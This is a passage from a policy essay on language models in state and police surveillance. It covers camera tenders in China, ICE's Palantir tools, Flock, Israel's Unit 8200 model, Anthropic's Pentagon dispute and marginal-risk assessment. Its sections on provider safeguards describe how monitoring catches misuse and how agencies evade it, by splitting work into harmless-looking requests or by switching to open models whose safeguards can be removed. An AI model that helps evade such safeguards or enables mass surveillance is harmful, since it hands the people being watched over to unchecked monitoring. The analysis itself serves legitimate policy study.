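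The prices are modest. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, set aside 900,000 yuan ($132,455) for 175 high-definition cameras with software to detect abnormal behavior, or about $757 per camera. By Patel's estimate, $757 would pay a hosting company to analyze one camera's footage for about two years and five months. In the 12 tenders Olcott reviewed, budgets ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. Analysts estimate that buying and installing the first generation of cameras nationwide, in the mid-2010s, cost 300 billion yuan.

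Money problems are slowing the upgrade. The new cameras can cost up to three times as much as older equipment, and some local governments have paid Hikvision late or not at all for earlier work. The first deployments were mostly in crowded city districts, including areas around military and government buildings.

The only result Olcott reports is an industry executive's remark that the upgrade "saves a lot of time" for police forces that already have it, notably in Hangzhou. The remark probably applies best to searching, where an officer who types a description can ignore the wrong clips and needs to find the woman in the red hat only once. Automatic alerts are harder to get right. In the tests described earlier, even the best small model would have raised about 13 false alarms per camera per day, and the tenders don't show whether the Chinese products do better.

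Many of the listed alerts in what officials call "predictive policing" only detect something that has already begun, such as a growing crowd or someone entering a restricted area. Others require a guess about intentions, such as an alert for a person lingering by a bridge who might be suicidal. Pei, who wrote *The Sentinel State*, told Olcott that the old system was bad at understanding the intentions of people the police weren't already watching. The tests of predicting actions from video suggest that the new system may be bad at this too.

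Such searches also attract interest outside China. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an official from an unnamed European country that uses the technology in its cities. The official called it "the holy grail of surveillance" because it looks for behavior instead of objects. For example, it can look for a vehicle that has driven past the same place several times in a short period.

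### American agencies and their unnamed models

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) must publish an inventory of its uses of AI. The January 2026 edition listed more than 200 uses, nearly 37 percent more than in July 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Much of the growth came from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

One of ICE's systems does three of the tasks from the first section. DHS's inventory entry *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes a tool from the software company Palantir that handles tips sent through a website. A language model writes a short English summary of each tip, whatever the original language, and recommends a category from a fixed list. Analysts can also have it translate the full tip. The entry describes the models only as "commercially available" and says that ICE did not train them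 further on its own data. They could be closed models or open-weight ones that Palantir hosts.

A second Palantir tool, ELITE, does entity extraction. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* explains that addresses in arrest records and warrants are often hard to read or buried in text. ELITE extracts them so that deportation officers know where to look. DHS doesn't disclose which model the tool uses. Judging by controlled tests, a small model could probably do most of this work, since copying out an explicit address is among the easier tasks. ICE has published no error rate, and a wrong address could send armed officers to a stranger's home.

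DHS decided that ELITE is not a "high-impact" system, on the grounds that the tool only supplies addresses and isn't the main basis for any decision about a person. FedScoop counted 46 systems that federal rules presume to be high-impact but that DHS reclassified in this way, and 51 that DHS accepted as high-impact. The reclassified systems are exempt from the stricter risk controls. An agency that treats a model's output as only a lead can therefore use a less accurate model and do less to check it.

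The only model FedScoop names in its account of the January inventory is OpenAI's GPT-4, which ICE used to score job applicants. Earlier DHS pilots may have included an open-weight model. TechYes reports that DHS worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2024, and that one pilot was meant to search and summarize investigative reports. Meta's language models were open-weight at the time, but the article doesn't identify which company worked on which pilot.

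The lack of named open-weight models is weak evidence that DHS doesn't use any, because the inventories omit a lot. Records released after a lawsuit showed that ICE operated about 42 AI tools in May 2024, according to Lawfare, while the public inventory listed 23. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that an earlier edition of the DHS inventory included performance information for only 16 percent of the tools from contractors.

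The inventory can also overstate what DHS has, and even its "deployed" label is not always reliable. TechYes describes a federal audit of two supposed AI systems at the department, one of which did not use AI. In July 2026, DHS published an update that filled in most of the missing information on risk controls for high-impact systems. The update also withdrew some earlier claims that systems were in use, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

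### Flock and social media monitoring

Flock's cameras record license plates for police across the United States. In August 2026, WIRED reported that the company had built an AI tool called OS Investigate, which can search for people and vehicles by how they move. *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the findings. Fourteen of the ready-made searches that WIRED examined need no plate, name or physical description. One flags vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Another starts with people arrested more than twice in two years, maps their homes and requests a detailed report on three of them.

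Flock says the tool is still in testing. WIRED's reporters reconstructed it from files exposed through the company's login pages. The files showed the searches and the intended steps, but not the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers. The model's name and accuracy are not public.

Much of the tool's power comes from connecting camera records to arrest files, emergency calls and commercial identity databases, so the model may not be the most important part. A language model could turn an officer's request into a database query and write up the results, which are fairly modest tasks. Ordinary software could run the query itself, such as finding every vehicle that stopped at three shops, long before language models existed. Mistakes also become serious when records are connected, since two cars often seen together may belong to people who have never met.

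Several American agencies monitor social media, but published descriptions of the software give little detail, and none of those cited here identifies a model. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) lists "Open Source and Social Media Analysis" among the Department of Homeland Security's law enforcement systems. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (2026) includes social media review among ICE's new AI applications. Customs and Border Protection uses a commercial product called Babel to look for threats in social media accounts, according to Brookings' *How tech powers immigration enforcement*.

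Police can monitor political posts without AI, as a case from Philadelphia illustrates. For *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a bulletin from an intelligence center inside the city's police department. Its staff had collected online posts against data centers and concluded that extremists were likely to be interested in attacking these facilities, though they acknowledged having no specific information about plans to do so in the area. Their examples included jokes, among them a Facebook meme and references to a fictional anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*. The article doesn't indicate that a language model found or read the posts, and a keyword search would have been enough to find them.

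### Israel's Arabic model and Microsoft's withdrawal

Unit 8200 of Israeli military intelligence trained a language model on communications it had intercepted. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported in March 2025 that the unit had gathered about 100 billion words of Arabic, including private phone calls and text messages of Palestinians in the occupied territories. Intelligence officers would be able to ask the finished model about the people they were monitoring. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had started using it.

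The Israeli unit needed its own model partly because existing ones were trained on formal written Arabic and were weaker in spoken dialects. China has a similar problem with Uyghur and Tibetan. In both cases a ready-made model was apparently not good enough, and the government had the recordings or the money to train a better one, but few police forces have either. The size and accuracy of the Israeli model are not public, so it is unclear from this case how small such a model could be.

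A separate investigation by the same outlets, published in August 2025, found that Unit 8200 stored a vast archive of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In September, Microsoft announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. It did not mention the Arabic model in the announcement.

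Microsoft based its review on its own business records and said it had not looked at the customer's data. It acted only after journalists published what the unit was doing. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the archive out of Microsoft's European data center within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Storing millions of hours of calls takes far more equipment than running a small model, so a surveillance agency may depend on a cloud company even if it has its own analysis software.

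### What older tools already did

Police did much of this work before they had language models. China's censorship system still uses keyword filters and lists of banned phrases alongside newer software. In 2020, according to a police newspaper that Ryan and colleagues cite, Hangzhou's system matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Face recognition is still spreading. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) reports that the city will use it to track criminal suspects, and will also use software that monitors crowds and reads license plates.

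Some of the newer proposals also need less AI than they appear to. One of the patents that China Media Project describes, from a university in Chongqing, is for rating people who petition the government for help. Someone counts as high-risk if they have been without steady work for over a year, have reportedly stayed indoors for seven days or more, or have posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month. A simple program could apply the first two rules to existing records. Only the third requires software that can identify inflammatory comments, and a small model could probably do that.

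Language models make the largest difference with free text and unlabeled video. A face recognition system can find a known person in a crowd, but it can't process ten thousand tips in several languages or find someone by the color of their hat. An agency that once had to choose its targets before searching can now search for people who fit a description.

Governments used the older systems despite their poor accuracy. In Xinjiang, police used a platform that combined surveillance data and flagged people as suspicious. Errors in early versions wrongly marked some people as high-risk, but the police had orders to follow the platform without question.

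## Whether restricting frontier models still limits surveillance

Refusing a government access to a frontier model does little to stop it from sorting, translating or summarizing messages, because it can use an open-weight model or go to another company. Restrictions matter more for hard reasoning and for engineering a surveillance system, and they affect users with little money or skill more than major states. The best-documented test came in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass domestic surveillance. About six months later, the department had moved roughly 90 percent of its classified work to other suppliers.

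### The substitution argument

According to the substitution argument, denying an actor a frontier model does not stop them from carrying out a task if the best open model they can run is good enough for it.

Whether restricting frontier models still limits surveillance can depend on the task and on the actor, since few actors can run the largest open models. An agency might have an open model that is good enough to label Marta's message as a planned gathering, but not to work out which Iván she means.

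The argument is only about prevention. The frontier model might still do the task faster or with fewer mistakes, in which case the restriction costs the actor something:

loss from the restriction = value with the denied model − value with the best remaining option

The best alternative to a restricted frontier model could be an open model, a closed model from a rival company, or people reading messages. If a rival sells an equally good model without the restriction, those conducting surveillance lose almost no capability, even if every open model is poor.

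### A cost model from propaganda

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated this loss for propagandists who need large numbers of social media posts. They can pay people to write the posts, use a closed model whose provider monitors its customers, or run an open model that nobody monitors. If they use a model, a person checks each draft before posting it. When the closed model's provider catches a propagandist, it closes the account, and the propagandist loses some time opening another.

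What monitoring can achieve depends on which models are good enough to be cheaper than human writers:

| Models that are good enough | What the propagandist prefers | Most that monitoring can do |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Human writers | Nothing |
| The open model, which is also the better one | The open model | Nothing |
| Only the closed model | The closed model | Force a return to human writers |
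| Both, but the closed model is better | The closed model | Force a switch to the open model |

An example shows how much the last two cases differ. Suppose a propagandist pays a writer $5 an hour to produce 12.5 posts an hour, so each post costs 40 cents. Checking a model's draft takes a fifth as long as writing a post, so it costs 8 cents, and generating the draft costs another cent. The propagandist can use 80 percent of the closed model's drafts and 72 percent of the open model's, so the open model produces 90 percent as many usable drafts.

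| Method | Cost per usable post | Cost of 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 40 cents | $4 million |
| Open model | 12.5 cents | $1.25 million |
| Closed model without monitoring | 11.25 cents | $1.125 million |

If there were no open model, monitoring could add almost $2.9 million to the propagandist's costs before human writers became the cheaper choice. With the open model available, it can add only $125,000. In general:

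most that monitoring can add per usable post = *c*/*p*₂ − *c*/*p*₁

Here *c* is the cost of generating and checking one draft, *p*₁ is the share of the closed model's drafts that are usable, and *p*₂ is the share for the open model.

If each closed account costs the propagandist an hour of work, or $5, the propagandist would switch to another model once the provider catches one draft in 500. Catching a larger share would therefore not raise the propagandist's costs any further.

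Musser took wages and output from reports about Russian propaganda jobs and ran the cost calculation with 10,000 random combinations of inputs. With an open model 90 percent as good as the closed one, and both producing usable text more than half the time, the best possible monitoring added less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts. Without an open model, it could add up to about $3.5 million. On average, a model was cheaper than human writers if at least a quarter of its drafts were usable.

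### From posts to intercepted messages

The same limit applies to surveillance, but it can be much higher. Checking a post is quicker than writing one, so a propagandist saves money even if someone checks every draft. Checking a message's label means reading the message, which is about as much work as labeling it, so a surveillance agency saves money only if its staff leave most messages unread. The agency also never sees the messages that the model wrongly passed over, whereas a propagandist can throw out a bad draft and generate another.

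A small difference in error rates can then become a large difference in cost. In the earlier search for 1,000 people among 100 million, suppose a closed model and an open model both find 900 of them, but the closed model wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent people and the open model 1 percent. If each flag takes ten minutes to review and reviewers earn $20 an hour, the review costs about $336,000 with the closed model and $3.3 million with the open one. An agency denied the closed model would therefore pay about $3 million more. These error rates are invented, and a major state could easily pay the difference, but a small agency might give up the search.

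Secrecy gives intelligence agencies a reason to avoid closed models. A propagandist caught using one loses an hour, but an agency that uses one may reveal whom it is watching. An agency that will not take this risk would choose an open model even if the provider of the closed model never banned anyone, so monitoring by that provider would not hinder it further.

Musser also considers fixed costs, such as hardware and the work of adapting an open model. These matter most to small users. In the propaganda example, human writers would cost $40,000 for a user who needed only 100,000 posts. If setting up the open model cost $200,000, human writers would be the cheaper fallback, and monitoring could take away most of the benefit of AI. If a $3,000 workstation were enough, the open model would cost about $15,500 in total, still much less than the writers.

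### Anthropic's refusal

When Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began, Claude was one of the few models available on the Pentagon's classified networks, mostly through Palantir's Maven platform. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26.

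Amodei (2026), explaining Anthropic's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but objected to mass domestic surveillance. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and he argued that powerful AI could assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

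The Pentagon argued that the restriction was unnecessary because law and policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. But Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that the Pentagon does not count its purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance. It cites a 2020 report that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. If purchases like these don't count, a promise to obey the law still allows much of what Amodei was worried about.

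The Pentagon also did not want to depend on a supplier that could cut it off. Dwarkesh Patel thinks this would have been a good reason for it to turn down the contract with Anthropic. He compares the situation to Elon Musk selling Starlink to the military while keeping the right to cancel if he decided that Congress had not authorized a war. But Patel strongly objects to the government punishing Anthropic instead of simply buying elsewhere.

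On March 3, Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government used two laws against the company, and the courts have ruled differently on them. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

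The majority in Washington thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This reasoning makes effective safeguards a commercial liability, because a government customer has more reason to replace a company that is better able to enforce its limits.

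Anthropic petitioned the appeals court again on October 13. In November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems.

### What OpenAI agreed to

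OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, within hours of Hegseth declaring Anthropic a risk. It announced three "red lines" against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. Two of these closely resemble the limits Anthropic had refused to drop.

Critics doubted that the contract backed them up, because it allowed use for "all lawful purposes". *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that these purposes could include searching a large database of bought messages and giving every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reported that neither Boaz Barak nor a colleague at OpenAI could point to a clause that ruled out bulk analysis of commercial data.

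On March 2, OpenAI announced additional contract wording that addressed this gap. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract now explicitly bars domestic surveillance of US persons, including through commercially acquired personal data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

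The new wording improves on "all lawful purposes", but it still leaves room for dispute. The digital rights group EFF objects that it prohibits only "deliberate" tracking, when agencies often obtain Americans' data incidentally. For example, an agency that taps an undersea cable to find foreign terrorists may also pick up messages from millions of Americans. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) quotes a critic who points out that the Pentagon could later change the policies the contract refers to.

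Barak puts less weight on the contract's wording than on whether OpenAI can build safeguards that work and monitor how the department uses its models. He was also glad that the company would not start with the intelligence agencies, which handle the most sensitive work. The contract does not cover domestic agencies such as the FBI or Immigration and Customs Enforcement, so its restrictions do not affect what those agencies do with other AI tools.

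### Eight suppliers, two of them open

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" and says the department wants to avoid being locked into one supplier.

Two of the eight companies focus on open models. According to TechSpot, Nvidia's deal centers on its Nemotron family, which customers can inspect and modify. Reflection, an Nvidia-backed startup, is working on open models but had not released one when the Pentagon announced the agreement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, calls open source "a new effort here at the department" in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

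Palantir launched a product from this effort in June. The software lets US agencies adapt Nemotron models and run them in classified settings, as Edwards (2026) describes in *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*. An agency that uses it could keep its data and its modified model to itself. Neither the launch announcement nor the May announcement mentions domestic surveillance.

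The models that replaced Claude seem to have been mostly closed. On September 10, just over 180 days after the order to remove Claude, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the move was complete and that Palantir's work had switched months earlier. He also praised ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had a clear interest in making the switch sound easy, but a government that can replace a deeply embedded model in about six months can't lose much when one company refuses.

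Musser's formula gives a similar answer. In the propaganda example, if the fallback were a rival model 98 percent as good as the original, losing access would add only about $23,000 to the cost of 10 million posts. The Pentagon could choose among several rivals to Claude, so its experience supports the substitution argument but does not show that open models were good enough to replace Claude. Open models do strengthen the Pentagon's bargaining position, because it would still have Nemotron if all the closed suppliers refused.

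Several of the eight companies have said that the military will not use their technology for mass surveillance, but the public can't easily check this. According to a July letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), the Pentagon had published no meaningful information about the safeguards in these contracts. The restrictions could be as strong as Anthropic's or little more than a promise to obey the law.

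### Why mass surveillance is easier to catch

The best argument for company safeguards is Barak's point that they don't have to be perfect, because mass surveillance has to be massive. If a safeguard has a chance λ of detecting each improper request, and the detections are independent, the chance that it detects at least one of *n* requests is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

Suppose a safeguard catches one improper request in 10,000. Someone who makes 20 requests about an ex-partner has a 0.2 percent chance of being caught. An agency that makes 10,000 requests has a 63 percent chance, and one that makes a million is almost certain to be caught. A very weak safeguard can therefore expose a program that reads a whole country's messages, if the company can review what the safeguard detects and act on it.

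However, detections are unlikely to be independent. If a safeguard can't recognize one request to translate and summarize a message as surveillance, it will probably miss the next million like it. The request may look identical whether the sender is in Tehran or Texas. Barak himself gives the example of an AI agent at the tax authority, which might have no way of knowing that someone had chosen the person it was auditing for political reasons, because it sees only its own task. Monitoring would have to look at patterns across many requests, such as how many different Americans an agency asks about in a week.

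Fewer people can notice such patterns in a classified setting, and Barak acknowledges that secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. He wants the industry to test for and report on the risk of mass surveillance as it does for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Such tests could show whether a safeguard that stops obvious requests also works when an agency splits the job into thousands of harmless-looking pieces.

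Monitoring can also reveal an operation that it doesn't stop. ChatGPT refused to help a user with an operation against Sanae Takaichi, but the user later returned with a status report. Developers of open models lose this visibility, however large the program becomes, and users can remove the models' built-in safeguards. Barak's argument therefore holds for customers as long as they need a particular company's model.

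Strict gating also conflicts with Barak's argument, in the later essay *All Watched Over*, that governments and a few AI companies should not be the only ones with access to advanced AI. He also regrets that the United States is falling behind in open-weight models. Widely available models keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but they also let a police agency avoid those companies' rules.

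### How much time a restriction buys

Some supporters of restrictions argue that more capable AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible, as well as making old methods cheaper. According to Just Security, older systems combined databases by matching shared details, such as a phone number, but a language model can recognize a person from what they write and how they write it, even if no identifier connects the texts. An analyst can also ask the model an open-ended question, such as who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against immigration enforcement.

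Just Security attributes these abilities to language models in general, "even off-the-shelf products", so its argument is not specifically about frontier models. The tests of linking accounts are better evidence for a frontier advantage, because adding a reasoning stage helped most when the user could accept very few mistakes. But the models tested are now about a year old, and the best open models have probably caught up with them.

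Patel similarly suggested that the best closed models of early 2027 might be capable of mass surveillance and that open models would match them by late 2027 or 2028. If he is right, even a restriction that every leading company enforced would delay a well-equipped government by about a year. A government limited to cheaper hardware might have to wait longer.

How much a year's delay protects people depends on how long the information stays useful. If police learn about Thursday's meeting at the library a year late, they can no longer break it up. But an agency that stores its intercepts can run a better model on them when one becomes available and still learn who organized the meeting. A delay therefore protects current activities much better than people whose messages are already on file.

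Legislators could use the time to restrict what data agencies may obtain. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Just Security reports that similar bills are still pending. Unlike a company's usage terms, such a law would apply whichever model an agency runs. So far, though, the executive branch has moved faster than Congress. In June 2026, the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rules on AI in national security and replaced them with a memorandum that requires agencies to respect privacy law but gives no details on how.

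### Building the system

One US official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government computers took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official blamed the government's general AI platform, which couldn't connect to an inbox or let users build their own agents. This is one person's estimate about office work, but it suggests that integration can matter more than which frontier model an agency has.

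Surveillance systems need a lot of this work. Someone has to connect phone records to subscriber lists, handle formats that change without warning, and find out why half of yesterday's audio files are empty. A strong coding model can do much of it, as Claude did for the consultant who built Mali's platform.

Restrictions on coding help could therefore delay a new surveillance system but could not shut down one already built. Effective restrictions would require distinguishing a phone company's billing software from a spy agency's database, and much of the code may be the same. Few requests reveal their purpose as clearly as one to remove a warrant check.

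The delay would probably be short for a large government, which can hire contractors, buy a finished product, or use another leading coding model. Losing access to a frontier model would most affect people trying to do the work of an engineering team alone.

### What a refusal can teach other companies

Patel values Anthropic's refusal even though he expects open models to serve as a substitute. He argues that once governments have the technology, people's only protection against its abuse is a shared expectation that their country doesn't behave that way. A company that gives up a large contract to defend that expectation may strengthen it even if the customer finds another supplier.

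Later events give him some support. OpenAI added its wording on commercial data days after Anthropic's refusal and the public criticism of its own deal. Other suppliers have said publicly that the Pentagon won't use their models for mass surveillance. Without the dispute, few people would have paid attention to what the contracts said about bought data. Barak notes that the Pentagon's previous contract with Anthropic had attracted relatively little attention.

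But other companies also learned that a refusal can hurt a company. Anthropic says the government's designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters. Patel lists other ways a president could pressure an AI company, including through power plant permits, antitrust cases, and contracts with the firms that supply its chips and funding. A rival might therefore quietly accept "any lawful use". It is too early to tell which lesson will influence companies more.

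A norm among AI companies also has limited reach. Nvidia could refuse to sign a contract with an agency, but it could not stop the agency from downloading a Nemotron model. The norm would affect how officials use open models only if the officials themselves shared it, or if voters and judges who could hold them to account did. Patel therefore wants laws that restrict how governments use AI. He opposes giving the government broad power to regulate AI companies because he thinks it would use that power to punish refusals like Anthropic's.

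### Who a restriction would stop

Restricting frontier models has almost no effect on a major state's ordinary surveillance analysis. The United States has several frontier suppliers and can also use open models. China has some of the best open models and is spending money on the languages those models handle poorly. Denying such a state an important ability for even a year would require nearly every leading company to refuse at the same time. Major states still want frontier models for some purposes. Breaking Defense noted reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos, which reportedly has strong hacking abilities, despite the administration's attempt to ban the company's products from government work. A large state may also depend on outside companies for storage, and Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli unit suggests that losing a cloud provider can be at least as disruptive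 as losing a model.

A poorer state has fewer ways to replace a frontier model. It may lack the hardware for the largest open models, and it has less influence over American companies. But it could still afford to sort text. Under the earlier assumptions about message volume and chip speed, about 670 AI chips, costing $20 million in total, could process all the text messages from 25 million SIM cards, the number that Mali's platform covers. If each set of instructions covered 100 messages, about 90 chips costing less than $3 million in total would be enough. Finding people who can build the system is harder, so restricting coding help would probably matter more here than restricting translation or summaries. But buying a finished platform from a foreign company would remove that obstacle.

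A police force usually buys its AI inside another company's product and may not know which model it contains. A restriction on that model would mainly affect the vendor. A vendor such as Flock or a camera manufacturer could switch to an open model, and officers might notice only that searches got slightly worse. Cities and courts have more direct controls, such as refusing to buy the product or requiring a warrant for certain searches. A force that wanted to build its own system could sort text on a laptop, but it would struggle to connect thousands of records as well as a frontier model can.

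Refusals are most likely to stop private stalkers, although Barak's argument about scale doesn't apply to them. Someone obsessed with an ex-partner can read a few hundred messages in an evening, so software that sorts them adds little. An agent that searches the web and identifies the owner of an anonymous account would be much more useful. The AI agent that identified two-thirds of the Hacker News users cost a few dollars per person. Reproducing it with an open model takes technical skill that many stalkers lack, so a refusal by an ordinary chatbot could end the attempt. The refusal has to come at the first request, because a stalker makes too few requests for monitoring to find a pattern.

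## How to assess all available models together

Most new models add little to what a surveillance agency could already do, because other models can do the same ordinary tasks. Each developer can therefore report that its own model adds little risk while the total risk keeps growing. Someone assessing all available models together would start with a task and a user, check whether that user already has a good enough model, and only then consider whether withholding another would make a difference.

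### How marginal risk became the usual question

AI companies mostly judge a new model against capability thresholds, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as levels of ability that trigger specific safeguards. These thresholds suit rare abilities, like guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, but are poorly suited to translating or summarizing, which nearly every language model can do.

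Another approach is to ask what a model adds to existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach for open-weight models, comparing them with closed models and with older tools such as web search. Its framework has six steps, which the right-hand column applies to a case the paper does not consider, a police force that wants to read a protest group's messages.

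| Step | Question for the police force |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who wants to read whose messages, and with what resources? |
| Existing risk | How many messages can its staff and keyword filters already get through? |
| Existing defenses | Do warrants, encryption or missing data stand in the way? |
| Marginal risk | How much more could it read with an open model than with a closed one or older software? |
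| Ease of defense | Could courts, lawmakers or the protesters respond? |
| Uncertainty | Which of these answers are guesses? |

Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to review seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects such as scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found six incomplete. None of the seven was about surveillance.

They also assessed two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so restricting access to them is generally not feasible. They recommended acting against the spread of the images and of models tailored to make them.

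Surveillance resembles the case of fake images in that many of the models are small and already widespread. But fake images do much of their harm by circulating, which gives online platforms a chance to remove them. An agency keeps its files on people private, so any control applied after the analysis has to apply to the agency itself.

The US government took up marginal risk later in 2024, when the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised the president on open-weight models. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

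1. It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, including AI models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. It comes from future models and goes beyond what models already released make possible.

Sorting messages by topic would probably fail the second and third conditions, because fine-tuned models far below 10 billion parameters already do it well. Message sorting is therefore a poor reason to restrict the next large open model, though the sorting may still cause harm. NTIA warns that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

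The size limit came from a presidential order, and NTIA acknowledged the limit's weakness. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on a number of benchmarks, although only the older model was large enough to be covered. NTIA found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the ecosystem and prepare to act.

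### Why small steps can hide a large change

The result of a marginal-risk assessment depends on its baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Repeated comparisons with a post-AI baseline can hide the growth in total risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open-weight releases against earlier ones a "slippery slope".

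Suppose each new open model cuts the cost of reviewing false flags by 15 percent. In the earlier search for 1,000 people among 100 million, that cost was about $3.3 million with the weaker model. After ten releases it would be about $650,000, although no single release would have looked important. A small agency that had given up on the search might then go ahead with it.

Companies have written moving baselines into their rules. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that the safety frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework at the time let it weaken its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm this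 rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that a safeguard protects nobody if an equally good model is available without it. According to Williams and colleagues, this holds for deliberate misuse only if bad actors know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

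Surveillance often does not meet the last condition. The consultant in Mali used Claude to build a platform that then ran on local models. An agency could also screen messages with a cheap open model and send the hard cases to a stronger closed one. If a company dropped its restrictions because open models can already summarize phone calls, it would make such combinations easier. Switching models can also be hard, especially for an agency without engineers.

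The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that fixed baselines are consistent but could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. It also warns that moving baselines may allow "risk creep", and it does not choose between the two. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count models their competitors have not yet released, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. For example, a company that expected a rival to accept "any lawful use" of its model could accept those terms first.

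The online discussion *Marginal risk is BS* includes a disagreement about how far one developer's marginal risk can fall below the total risk when only three to ten companies work at the frontier. Even with three, it can be far lower. If three suppliers are each 80 percent likely to accept a surveillance contract, and decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 99.2 percent. Without one of them, it is still 96 percent. Each supplier can truthfully say that it adds only about 3 percentage points, even though the agency is almost certain to find a supplier.

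### What to measure for each task

An ecosystem assessment needs both kinds of baseline. A comparison with 2023 would show how much AI has changed what an agency can do, and a comparison with today's models would show whether restricting the next one would help. For each task and type of user, the assessor would set a sufficiency threshold and then record:

- the smallest and cheapest open model that meets it;
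- the hardware and staff needed to run that model;
- how far ahead the best closed model is on the same task;
- how fast open models are closing the gap;
- how many such users have actually adopted an open model for the task.

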